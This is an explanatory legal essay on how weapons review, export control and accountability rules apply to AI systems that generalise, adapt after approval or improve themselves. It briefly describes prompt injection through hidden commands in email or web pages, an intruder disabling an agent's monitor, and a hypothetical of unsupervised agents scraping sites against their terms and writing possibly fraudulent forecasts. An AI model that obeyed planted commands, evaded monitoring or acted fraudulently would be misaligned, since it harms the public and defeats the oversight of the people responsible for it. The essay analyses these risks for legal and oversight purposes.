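# How national security law fits AI systems that adapt across tasks and improve themselves

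## What national security law assumes, and how adaptive AI differs

National security law is the body of rules that govern how a state defends itself, including the limits on what it may do. No single code contains it. American University Washington College of Law's *National Security and Intelligence*, a guide for law students, describes it as covering distinct legal disciplines, each with special allowances when the nation's defence is at stake. Definitions differ on whether it includes international law. Georgetown Law Library's *National Security Law Research Guide* covers military justice, emergency and war powers and intelligence law but excludes international law, while CNAS's *National Security Law*, the programme page of a Washington think tank, includes it. The wider definition suits this subject better because an AI system that a ministry buys at home and uses abroad comes under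 both domestic and international law.

Six branches of national security law matter most for AI. International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict fight, including whom and what they may attack. The law of state responsibility determines when a government is responsible for wrongful conduct by its soldiers, its agencies or private people it directs. Export control law requires a licence to send certain goods, software or know-how to certain foreign users. Defence procurement law governs how armed forces specify, test, accept and pay for what they buy. Emergency powers let a government go beyond its ordinary authority to meet a threat. In the United States, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings with foreign parties, and the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to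 fill government orders before others. Computer-crime law forbids entering or damaging computers without permission, and it becomes a security matter when the intruder works for a foreign intelligence service or the target is a power grid.

In *The Centaur's Dilemma*, Baker (2020), a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, examines how national security law applies to AI. Bunnell (2022), a former general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security, reviewed the book in *Preparing National Security Officials for the Challenges of AI*. According to the review, Baker gives this law three purposes: to establish authority to act and its boundaries, to provide a process for making decisions, and to express the nation's values. Each purpose presupposes that officials make the decisions. Baker also found that legislators and judges had made most of the relevant law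 long before today's AI existed.

### An actor, a weapon and a product

Those older rules lean on three assumptions, which lawmakers seldom spelled out because the facts rarely contradicted them.

One assumption of national security law is that there is an identifiable actor. When a soldier fires on a truck, investigators can look for the soldier, the commander who gave the order and the state whose uniform they wear. The rules on attack address people in that position. The U.S. Department of Defense press release *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. That duty requires someone to have the information and apply the presumption.

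The law also assumes a discrete weapon. Engineers can test a missile's range, warhead and error rate, and a lawyer can then assess the missile before anyone uses it in combat. American practice follows this order. In reply to a questionnaire from a Stockholm peace research institute, the U.S. Department of Defense said that an authorised attorney reviews the intended procurement or acquisition of a weapon for consistency with domestic law, arms control obligations and the law of war. A review at that stage is most useful if the weapon does not change between purchase and use.

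Export control also assumes that the product is fixed. A control list describes a machine tool by features that an inspector can measure, such as how many axes it moves along at once and how precisely it positions the cutting head. Whether a tool meets that description does not change from one year to the next. Somebody also has to sell and ship the tool. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey 2025) shows why the sale matters, because American restrictions on inbound and outbound investment apply to transactions, and a person who downloads open-source software does not enter into one.

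### Generality, adaptation and self-improvement

Bunnell describes artificial general intelligence as a machine that shifts from task to task, trains itself, and ultimately rewrites and improves its own programming. An AI system can have any one of these three properties without the others, and they raise problems for different parts of the law. Debate about AI and law often treats them as one property, as Bunnell's description does.

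A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, including ones its developer did not specify. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why this makes such models harder to test. The tester of a task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applications, knows what the system is for, sets aside cases with known outcomes, and counts how often the system gets them right. Another tester can repeat the exercise. A general-purpose model has no single defined use to test against, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and those scores are often only weakly linked to performance on a real job. Wang and colleagues add that a regulator who targets the model itself must rely on technical features, such as its size or the computing power behind it, which are poor guides to harm. A missile's range table therefore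 has no equivalent for a general-purpose model.

None of this requires the model to change. A general-purpose model frozen on a disconnected server is as general as ever.

Adaptation is change in a system's behaviour after approval or release, and narrow systems can adapt too. Massey cites Tesla's Autopilot, which only drives, but which the company keeps training on data from its customers' cars. A lawyer who approved such a system would know exactly what it was for, but a year later the lawyer's assessment of how it behaves could be out of date. Generality causes a different problem, because it makes the range of possible behaviour hard to assess even at the time of approval.

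Self-improvement means that AI systems do part of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, with or without human direction. It usually produces a new model, while the approved system keeps running unchanged. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points to Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that performs software engineering tasks that skilled engineers typically do. A developer that uses such an agent to work on the code for training its next model already has a modest form of self-improvement, with people still choosing the aims.

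Human engineers have always produced successors to their systems, so producing them faster does not create a new legal category. Self-improvement does change how quickly a reviewer's knowledge of one model stops being useful for judging the next, and how much of the design any human engineer can explain under questioning. Much of the work also happens on the developer's premises before release, where rules triggered by a sale or shipment mostly do not apply. Adaptation and self-improvement coincide in one case, when a system retrains itself while in service.

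### What changes after approval, and who changes it

"Adaptation" can refer to several events, which different people cause. Suppose a defence ministry approves an AI agent for planning deliveries of spare parts. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that plans and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The ministry is the deployer because it puts the model to use, and the company that built the model is the developer.

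The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, may change. The developer changes them when it ships an update, and the ministry changes them when it trains the model further on its own records, which is called fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues note that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its builders made it, and that the builders need not know how or why others are fine-tuning it. The party that understands the model best may therefore not know that it has changed. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune the model.

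An AI agent's instructions can change while its weights stay the same. Ministry staff can rewrite the standing instructions of an agent that plans spare parts supply, and by that afternoon it can be planning fuel convoys or strikes on enemy fuel convoys. Outside attackers can also redirect an agent that reads email or web pages, because it may follow commands they have hidden there.

Memory and tools can also change what an agent does. An agent that keeps notes from one job to the next builds up a record that shapes its later behaviour, so its ordinary work can change it without anyone deciding on the change. Tools usually come from the deployer, who might connect the agent to a payment system or a drone's flight software. The connection lets the model carry out actions it could previously only describe, without adding to its knowledge. A supplier may also alter a connected tool without telling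 the ministry.

Safeguards change too. The developer may trust a customer enough to loosen a filter that blocks certain requests. The ministry may drop the human approval step because it slows the work, and an intruder may switch off the monitor that records what the agent does.

Comparing the weights on the ministry's servers with the approved set would reveal new weights but none of the other changes in this example. A duty on the developer to report its updates would not cover most of the changes the ministry makes itself. Software engineers know a version of this problem from programs that reconfigure themselves while running. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) says that it becomes less clear in such programs which responsibilities belong to operators, developers and the machines themselves.

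### Whether the existing rules suffice

Lawyers approach these facts from two starting positions. On one view, law regulates people and effects, and a new machine does not change either of them. *Out of the loop*, an article on autonomous weapons, says that states have already struck a balance between military necessity and humanity, and that the issue is whether the new weapons comply with it. Schmitt (2013) draws on a remark by the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein that indiscriminate use of a weapon in a particular engagement does not make the weapon itself unlawful, so the remedy is to pursue the person who misused it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, observes that technology moved faster than the law of war well before AI, since the armies of the First World War dropped bombs from aircraft and fired chemical shells before anyone had agreed on rules for either.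 It favours a manual to clarify how existing law covers lethal autonomous weapons.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about civilian regulation, where they would base rules on uses and impacts instead of technical specifications. They only partly agree with this camp, because they also hold that some risks of general-purpose models need new policies.

History gives this view some support. A corporation has no body or mind, yet courts treat its officers' acts and knowledge as its own and fine it on that basis. An animal can't be questioned about why it acted, and the common law holds its keeper liable for the harm it does, without proof of carelessness if it belongs to a dangerous wild species. Malware has strained all three assumptions at once. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet far faster than he had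 expected. An American appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. Bunnell mentions malware that mutates to avoid detection, which makes the object unstable as well, though a prosecutor can still look for whoever released it.

The opposing view holds that the rules assume a decision-maker, a stable object and foreseeable behaviour, and that these assumptions fail for adaptive AI systems. Kolt describes a founder who gives a team of AI agents initial instructions and then leaves them unsupervised. One agent gathers material from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms, and another writes glowing forecasts for investors that might amount to fraud. The agents are not legal persons, and it is hard to hold the founder liable for what they did. Yet their conduct either complies with the law or breaks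 it, which makes them subjects of law in practice. Kolt also notes that California's and New York's statutes on frontier AI deal with the lack of a human actor by referring to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise treats the agent as an actor rather than a tool, and notes that a developer stands behind both the agent and its user, a complication that ordinary agency law lacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering AI systems because an agent has no registered identity through which consequences can reach it or the person behind it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that the law must reward and punish AI systems directly, and that it must first be able to tell them apart because a penalty that falls on the wrong system deters nothing. That argument assumes that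 agents weigh penalties against their goals, which is a large assumption, and the case against the existing rules doesn't depend on it.

The argument from foreseeability is stronger. Baker, in Bunnell's account, compares AI with nuclear command, where leaders may have minutes to respond to an attack; in a contest between algorithms they may have nanoseconds, so people must delegate their decisions in advance, partly to code. Afsah, in *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and National Security*, gives an example of why a human in the chain mattered. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders because he sensed a false alarm. When decisions are delegated in advance, a person still makes them, but earlier and with less information.

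This suggests that "no actor" overstates the difficulty. The ministry example has several actors, perhaps too many: the developer, the staff who rewrote the instructions, the supplier of a tool, and the intruder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises a related problem for liability when several agents interact, because it may be hard to establish when and how the failure occurred. There may be no single person who both controlled the outcome and could foresee it.

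The distinction between a weapon and its use is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. A missile's warhead is part of the weapon, and choosing the target is part of its use. With a general-purpose model, a paragraph typed by a user may be what turns an office assistant into a targeting aid. If that paragraph counts as use, a weapons reviewer has very little to review. If it counts as part of the weapon, every rewrite creates a new weapon. Schmitt wrote about purpose-built weapons in 2013, and his distinction still works well for them.

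Governments have not settled the matter either. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a Swiss broadcaster's report that most countries wanted binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them. A government's opposition to a treaty does not prove that it thinks current law adequate, but current law still applies for now. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would make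 foreseeable behaviour a condition of legality rather than a background fact. Three days after the conference, the ICRC (2026) published its president's address to the UN Security Council, using the title to demand that no weapon, technology or method of war put hostilities beyond human control.

The practical stakes differ from one assumption to the next, because different decisions depend on each.

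| Assumption | Example from before AI | Legal decisions that depend on it | What strains it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable actor | A soldier or an agency | Who may authorise force; whether a state answers for an act; whom another state may respond to; whom prosecutors charge, and with what intention or knowledge | Agents that act with little direction; several parties able to change one system |
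| Discrete weapon | A missile with a known effect | Whether a new weapon passes legal review; what precautions a commander must take; which tests a buyer can rely on | Generality; new instructions and tools |
| Fixed product | A machine tool on a control list | Whether an export needs a licence; whether a delivered system meets its contract; how long an approval lasts | Adaptation of every kind; successors that arrive faster through self-improvement |

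## Reviewing a weapon whose behaviour can change

A lawyer who reviews a new weapon has to predict how it will behave in battle. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The article is a single sentence and leaves the procedure, the standard of proof and the choice of reviewer to each state. No international body checks the result, and states need not publish it.

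### How a review proceeds

The duty begins with the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare, so a ministry should involve its lawyers well before it signs a production contract. "New" means new to that state, so a tank that another army has used for twenty years counts when a government buys it for the first time. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews adds that a state should review an approved weapon again after modifying it.

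The reviewer then works out whether Article 36 covers the item. The protocol does not define the article's terms. Lawyers usually take a weapon to be a device that kills, injures, damages or disables, and a means of warfare to include the equipment that forces use with the weapon to attack. A method of warfare is a way of fighting, such as bombing from high altitude. Starving the civilians of a besieged town is also a method, though the protocol forbids it.

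Next, the reviewer checks the weapon against the law. Treaties ban some weapons, including chemical and biological weapons and lasers designed to blind. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions bind only the states that accepted them. General rules cover everything else. A weapon is unlawful if it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, or if soldiers cannot aim it at a particular military target or contain its effects. The protocol also prohibits weapons expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage.

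A rifle rarely fails these tests, because the soldier decides whom to shoot. Software that picks targets takes over some of that decision, so its reviewer must also consider whether a commander using it could still distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm and call off an attack.

Reviewers examine the weapon's intended use, technical specification, test results and, if it injures people, medical data. In its commentary on the protocol, the ICRC accepts that people can misuse almost any weapon, so reviewers assess normal, expected use rather than every possible abuse. A general-purpose model has no such use until someone gives it a specific task. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who studied Article 36 reviews for the Stockholm institute SIPRI in 2017, argued that reviewers of autonomous weapons need proof of predictable and reliable behaviour, and that the necessary testing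 is difficult and expensive.

Each state decides who signs its legal reviews of weapons. In Sweden, a standing delegation with legal, military, medical and technical expertise examines arms projects. Elsewhere, one military lawyer may sign the legal opinion, which may include conditions, such as a ban on using the weapon near towns.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, but only a minority are known to run a regular review procedure. The United States, India and Israel have not joined. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, certainly forbids non-members to use unlawful weapons, but lawyers disagree about whether it also obliges them to hold reviews.

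### The American system

The United States has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. Its main text on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which creates two layers of review that people often confuse.

The first layer is a legal review before any purchase, which under the directive also covers modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The second is a policy review by senior officials. It applies only to some autonomous weapons, meaning those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. They must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for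 research. By then they need to see a completed legal review, test results under realistic conditions, and a monitoring regime that can detect changes in the environment, the data inputs and how people use the weapon.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate duty to hold a legal review, so that duty appears to still apply.

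The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A great deal therefore depends on how well officials carry out these reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the department with taking the process seriously but considered the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

The 2023 text may no longer be current. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered an update within 90 days, followed by a review every year. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the department met it, so anyone who relies on the 2023 rules should check for a newer version. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*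 explains that the secretary must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and give reasons. An internal directive is easier to change than a treaty, which is one practical difference between the American position and that of a state bound by Article 36.

### Whether software that recommends targets needs a review

Suppose the ministry from the earlier example gives its spare-parts agent the new task of reading drone imagery and listing enemy vehicles worth attacking. An officer chooses from the list. The ministry has bought no new weapon, and the missiles passed their review years ago.

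There are reasonable arguments for leaving the agent out of weapons review. A list does not itself injure anyone, and for an attack to be lawful, an officer must still verify the target and take precautions against harming civilians. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that a state remains responsible for what AI-enabled weapons do because a commander must authorise their use lawfully. She also lists logistics, maintenance and medical evacuation among the military uses of AI. Almost any of these systems can influence an attack, and reviewing every database and map as a weapon would leave lawyers little time to review the weapons themselves.

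Pacholska identifies who is responsible after a mistake, but she does not establish that the tool is reliable, and she expressly leaves the review of new weapons to other writers. Her example shows why this gap matters. Villagers fleeing an attack approach a military base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and the base's defence system classes them as a threat. In one version, sentries confirm the threat at a commander's request and he authorises fire. In the other, the system fires by itself. The software makes the same mistake both times, so a reviewer who examined only the second system would have missed it in the first.

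Those who favour review focus on what the software contributes to the decision. Project Maven, an American programme that began in 2017, uses machine learning to find objects of interest in drone footage, and people decide what to do about them. ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, describes it as a non-lethal application with lethal implications. ARI also doubts that analysts in the 2026 war with Iran could check AI recommendations as fast as they arrived. This is an advocate's reading of press reports, but it challenges a weak point in the case against review, which depends on an officer having time and independent information.

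*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning in ways that create risks such as misidentifying targets, if that learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force. Human approval would not exempt the system. The ministry's agent would meet both conditions once it began to list vehicles.

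In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande address the same problem through the definition of a weapon. They observe that officials still picture a drone or a munition when they apply the directive, although the software that commands the drones may choose the target. They want the term to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including one that runs only as software. Their reasoning is sound for software that can order a strike, but it applies less well to a tool that only advises, because an officer still decides whether to act on its list of targets. Elsewhere in the paper, they would include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, a far wider definition that might well cover the logistics software.

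The directive makes an odd distinction between similar software, based on whether it is part of a weapon system. The U.S. Department of Defense counts cueing and ranking targets for an operator among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. Ranking software built into a missile system therefore goes through the directive's testing and legal review. The same software on a headquarters computer may undergo neither, because the directive covers only weapon systems. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover an AI agent that attacks computer networks without supervision, though other legal rules still apply. While the update was pending, a Just Security article argued that the directive needs tighter definitions but not an overhaul. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well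 as by the weapons themselves.

Unlike the American definitions, Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, which offers a way to review these systems. An army whose analysts used to study each vehicle, and whose officers now choose from hundreds of machine-generated target nominations a day, has arguably adopted a new method of warfare even if it never bought a new weapon. On this reading, a reviewer would examine a general-purpose model only when its job is to nominate targets or estimate civilian harm, and would examine it together with the instructions, tools and data for that job. The review would exclude spare parts but include the paragraph of instructions that turned an office assistant into a targeting aid. States have not agreed on this reading, and a state that rejects it can still argue that an officer makes the final choice.

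### When a change calls for another review

An approval covers the system that the reviewer examined. Article 36 does not mention later changes, but a weapon that behaves very differently after a change is in substance a new weapon, which explains the ICRC guide's advice on modifications. The guide sets no numerical threshold for how different the behaviour must be.

The U.S. Department of Defense is more specific about its senior review. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version, and the difference takes the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive sets no such threshold for legal review, referring simply to modification.

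Suppose officials have approved an autonomous drone for attacking tanks in a European forest. Retraining its recognition software would change the algorithm, sending a modified version to hunt missile launchers would change the targets, and sending a modified version to a desert would change the environment. Each change could require the senior officials to review the drone again. These triggers apply only to modified versions, so they would not apply if the enemy began using inflatable tanks against an unmodified drone. Under a separate rule, the service that owns the weapon must monitor its design and operating environment and identify changes that call for more testing.

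Under the directive, engineers must test any change made after the initial operational tests to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. They also look for new "operating states", which describe what the system is doing at a given moment, such as searching, tracking or firing. Each new or revised state gets its own additional tests, as the department's director of testing directs. A change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole system again.

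This works well for conventional software. Older air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis follow explicit if-then rules, as ARI notes, and engineers can in principle trace why an input led to an output. It works less well for machine-learning models. Retraining may change which vehicles a drone recognises as tanks while leaving it with the same three states and the same path between them, so a tester who looked only for new states would miss the change.

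The rules are harder to apply to a weapon that learns in service. The directive refers to "any further changes to the system" and does not distinguish between a programmer's changes and those the system makes itself, so the natural reading is that it covers both. But a drone that adjusts its weights after every flight may change several times a day, and no testing programme can test every version. Forces will probably switch learning off before deployment and retrain the system on the ground.

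Legal writing has often concentrated on future weapons that could change their own rules beyond a set framework. Pacholska distinguishes these from existing autonomous weapons, which match what they sense against patterns that people have defined, and notes that many military experts regard the future kind as fantasy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise definitions that depend on such extreme thresholds, because those definitions exclude most of the systems armies already use. Their criticism is fair for reviews, since routine updates and new instructions can already make an approval out of date.

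### How many tests an update needs

Suppose the ministry will accept its agent for identifying enemy trucks only if tests show, at 95% confidence, that it gets fewer than 2% of cases wrong. No treaty sets this figure. The ministry also has to decide what counts as an error, since mistaking an ambulance for an army truck is worse than overlooking an army truck.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If the true error rate were exactly 2%, each trial would succeed with probability 0.98, and all *n* trials would succeed with probability 0.98ⁿ. The tester wants that probability to fall below 5%, so that a perfect run would be unlikely unless the true rate were lower. It is 5.03% after 148 trials and 4.93% after 149, so the agent needs 149 trials without a mistake. A perfect run of 50 shows only that the error rate is below about 6%.

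If a ministry decides before testing to tolerate one error, it needs a longer test, of 236 trials, to support the same claim.

A general-purpose system needs more testing because success at one task is poor evidence of success at another. If the agent has twenty tasks, such as identifying trucks, reading radio logs and estimating how many civilians are nearby, the ministry needs 149 trials for each. Even then, if all twenty tasks had a true error rate of 2%, each would have about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one passing would be 64%. To be 95% confident that all twenty error rates are below 2%, the ministry would need 297 error-free trials for each task.

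| Claim the tests should support, at 95% confidence | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| One task, error rate below about 6% | 50 |
| One task, error rate below 2% | 149 |
| Twenty tasks, each below 2%, judged separately | 2,980 |
| Twenty tasks, all below 2%, judged together | 5,940 |

An update can affect any of the tasks because the system uses the same weights for all of them, so a cautious tester would repeat the 2,980 trials after each update. If an expert needs ten minutes to set up and mark one trial, a full round takes almost 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks for one person. If the supplier shipped a new version every month, testing would require three experts working full time.

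Computers can score some trials automatically, and simulation makes trials cheaper. The U.S. Department of Defense tells testers to use automated tools whenever feasible. But simulated trials are good evidence of a weapon's performance only to the extent that the simulation resembles the battlefield, and someone still has to determine the correct answer for each case. A thousand variations on one photograph also provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

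### Why a good test result can stop being true

These numbers describe the conditions of the trials. If conditions change, the error rate can rise even though the system hasn't changed, and the old results won't show the increase. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. Such a model tends to report high confidence in its wrong answers, so its operator may not notice the errors.

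Testing can itself make a weapon less dependable outside the test conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. As engineers repeatedly adjust it to do better in those trials, it can become too closely fitted to them and may then fail in the tropics, even though its training included tropical scenes.

A small share of unfamiliar cases can invalidate a test result. Suppose the ministry's agent misidentifies 1% of vehicles under test conditions. If one mission in ten now takes place in dust storms, where it misidentifies 30%, the overall error rate is 3.9%, almost twice the permitted level. An enemy who learns which conditions cause errors will try to create more of them. The directive therefore calls for tests against adaptive adversaries, though testers can only include the tricks they have thought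 of.

### Ways to keep an approval up to date

Freezing the system is the simplest remedy. The ministry fixes the weights, the instructions and the list of tools, clears the memory between missions, and allows no change without a review. The test results then still apply to the system in use. However, a frozen system cannot learn from a war in which the other side is learning. CSIS reports that Delta, the software with which Ukraine coordinates its drones, grew one application at a time as the fighting required. A force that had frozen it early would not have had live video analysis. Freezing is also in tension with the American directive, which requires proof that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. And a ministry that reaches a model through the developer's servers needs the developer's agreement to freeze it.

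Another approach is to limit the tasks a weapon may perform and the places where it may be used. The directive already requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and the ICRC has called for limits on the targets, duration and geographical scope of autonomous weapons. Allowing fewer tasks also reduces the number of trials needed, from 2,980 for twenty tasks to 447 for three. But narrow limits give up much of the versatility for which a ministry would buy a general-purpose model, and geographical limits may need to change as front lines move. A written instruction to stay within the limits is weak protection if staff can quickly rewrite it, so it is safer to withhold the tools and data that other tasks would need.

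Approving a range of changes in advance would allow some updates without a new review. Regulators of civilian products use versions of this approach. The directive's senior review partly follows it, because a modification within the scope of the original approval does not go back to the senior officials. A recent American memorandum on counter-drone weapons applies a similar rule to safety reviews. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which carries the official announcement. Lawyers will generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information.

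It is hard to know in advance which changes are harmless. A small adjustment meant to help a machine-learning model recognise trucks may also affect how it recognises ambulances. Small changes also accumulate. If each update may raise the error rate by 0.3 percentage points over the previous version, ten updates can raise it by three points. Engineers should therefore compare every update with the version that the lawyers approved. The rule should name the tests an update must pass, because the size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect.

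Continuous testing allows the system to change and checks it throughout its service, with standard trials for each update and monitoring in the field. It is the best remedy for changes in the environment, which the other three can miss. It is also the most expensive, and monitoring often detects a fault only after it has harmed someone. In combat, nobody may ever learn whether a burnt-out truck was carrying soldiers. Testers also need to replace their trials regularly, or engineers will fit the system to the tests, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe.

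Testing an AI system throughout its life depends on people who monitor it after deployment and people who teach the department's guidelines, and the Pentagon may not have enough of either. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor their system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is small, since the department has more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models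 that the department uses, which would provide part of what these staff need.

These remedies work best together. A ministry can freeze its agent between reviews, restrict it to a few tasks, allow minor updates that pass a fixed set of tests, and watch for changes in its behaviour in the field. Lawyers should review any new task, whatever the test results, because the earlier reviewer did not consider whether that task was lawful.

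The arrangement becomes harder to maintain when AI systems write the updates, because they can produce changes faster than reviewers can read them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect in September 2026. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, and each project must keep a record of the models and versions it used. The record helps a weapons reviewer establish what has changed. Human approval is more useful for ordinary code, which an engineer can read line by line, than for a retrained model. A reviewer can't tell from millions of altered weights which trucks the system will now mistake for tanks, and so must again rely on repeated trials.

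## Authorising and overseeing autonomous military action

After a weapon passes its review, someone still has to order its use, and that decision raises different legal questions. Suppose the autonomous anti-tank drone from the previous section belongs to a country whose neighbour has just invaded. The reviewers concluded that forces could use the drone lawfully in certain conditions. Whether a particular attack is lawful depends on what the government, the commander and the operator know when they send the drone into the forest.

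### From the cabinet to the drone

Ministers decide whether to fight. The UN Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. To act in self-defence, ministers must know that an attack has begun, or on a widely held view is imminent, and that force is necessary to stop it. The overall scale of their response must also fit that need. Ministers set war aims and geographical limits and approve rules of engagement, the standing orders on when forces may fire, but they seldom choose individual targets. Permission to use weapons that choose their own targets belongs in those rules. A minister who grants it needs to know how often such weapons make mistakes, but not which individual targets they will hit.

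The most detailed law applies to the commander. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and states outside the protocol accept much of the article as customary law. The rule of distinction allows the commander to attack only fighters and military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage at the time. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit.

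With an ordinary missile, the commander applies these rules to a known point on a map. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, as Anews explains. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon could make within the permitted area and time.

Lawyers disagree about whether a mission with several strikes counts as one attack, and the answer can change whether a strike is lawful. Suppose the commander expects a group of drones to destroy ten tanks and kill four civilians, all of them near one tank parked beside a clinic. Four deaths may not be excessive for destroying ten tanks but may well be for destroying one. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander must keep the drones away from the clinic or require a person to approve any strike near it. Even if the whole mission counts as one attack, the duty of precaution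 usually leads to the same order, because excluding one small area sacrifices little military advantage.

The operator enters the boundaries, time limit and types of target, launches the drones and watches them. The operator can see things that the commander could not have known when signing the order, such as fog over the trees or refugees on the forest road. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An operator can do this only with a picture of what the drone is about to hit, time to react and a working radio link. If jamming is likely to cut the link, precautions such as a short flight time or a setting that brings the drone home when it loses contact have to be in place before launch.

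The drone has no legal duties. Its pattern-matching works best for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus looks the same throughout, but an attacker may lawfully strike it only while it is carrying soldiers.

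A general-purpose agent would make the commander's task harder. If an officer tells it to stop an enemy column, it may decide to destroy a bridge instead of the tanks. A bridge is a military objective only if its location, purpose or current use makes it one, so someone must assess the circumstances at the time, including who else is crossing. If no one in the chain of command considered the bridge, the attack would go ahead without this legally required assessment.

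### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harm for which no one could fairly answer. He called this the responsibility gap. In outline, his argument is:

1. A person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to make it behave differently.
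2. A machine that learns in use follows rules that no person wrote.
3. Its maker and its operator therefore cannot, even in principle, predict everything it will do.
4. So neither of them has enough control to be responsible for those actions, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept the gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added the moral premise that fighting a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He then argued that no one can be responsible for the deaths these weapons cause: the programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, the commander's orders do not determine which target it chooses, and punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded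 that using such weapons would be unethical, and compared them to child soldiers, who act with some independence but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do.

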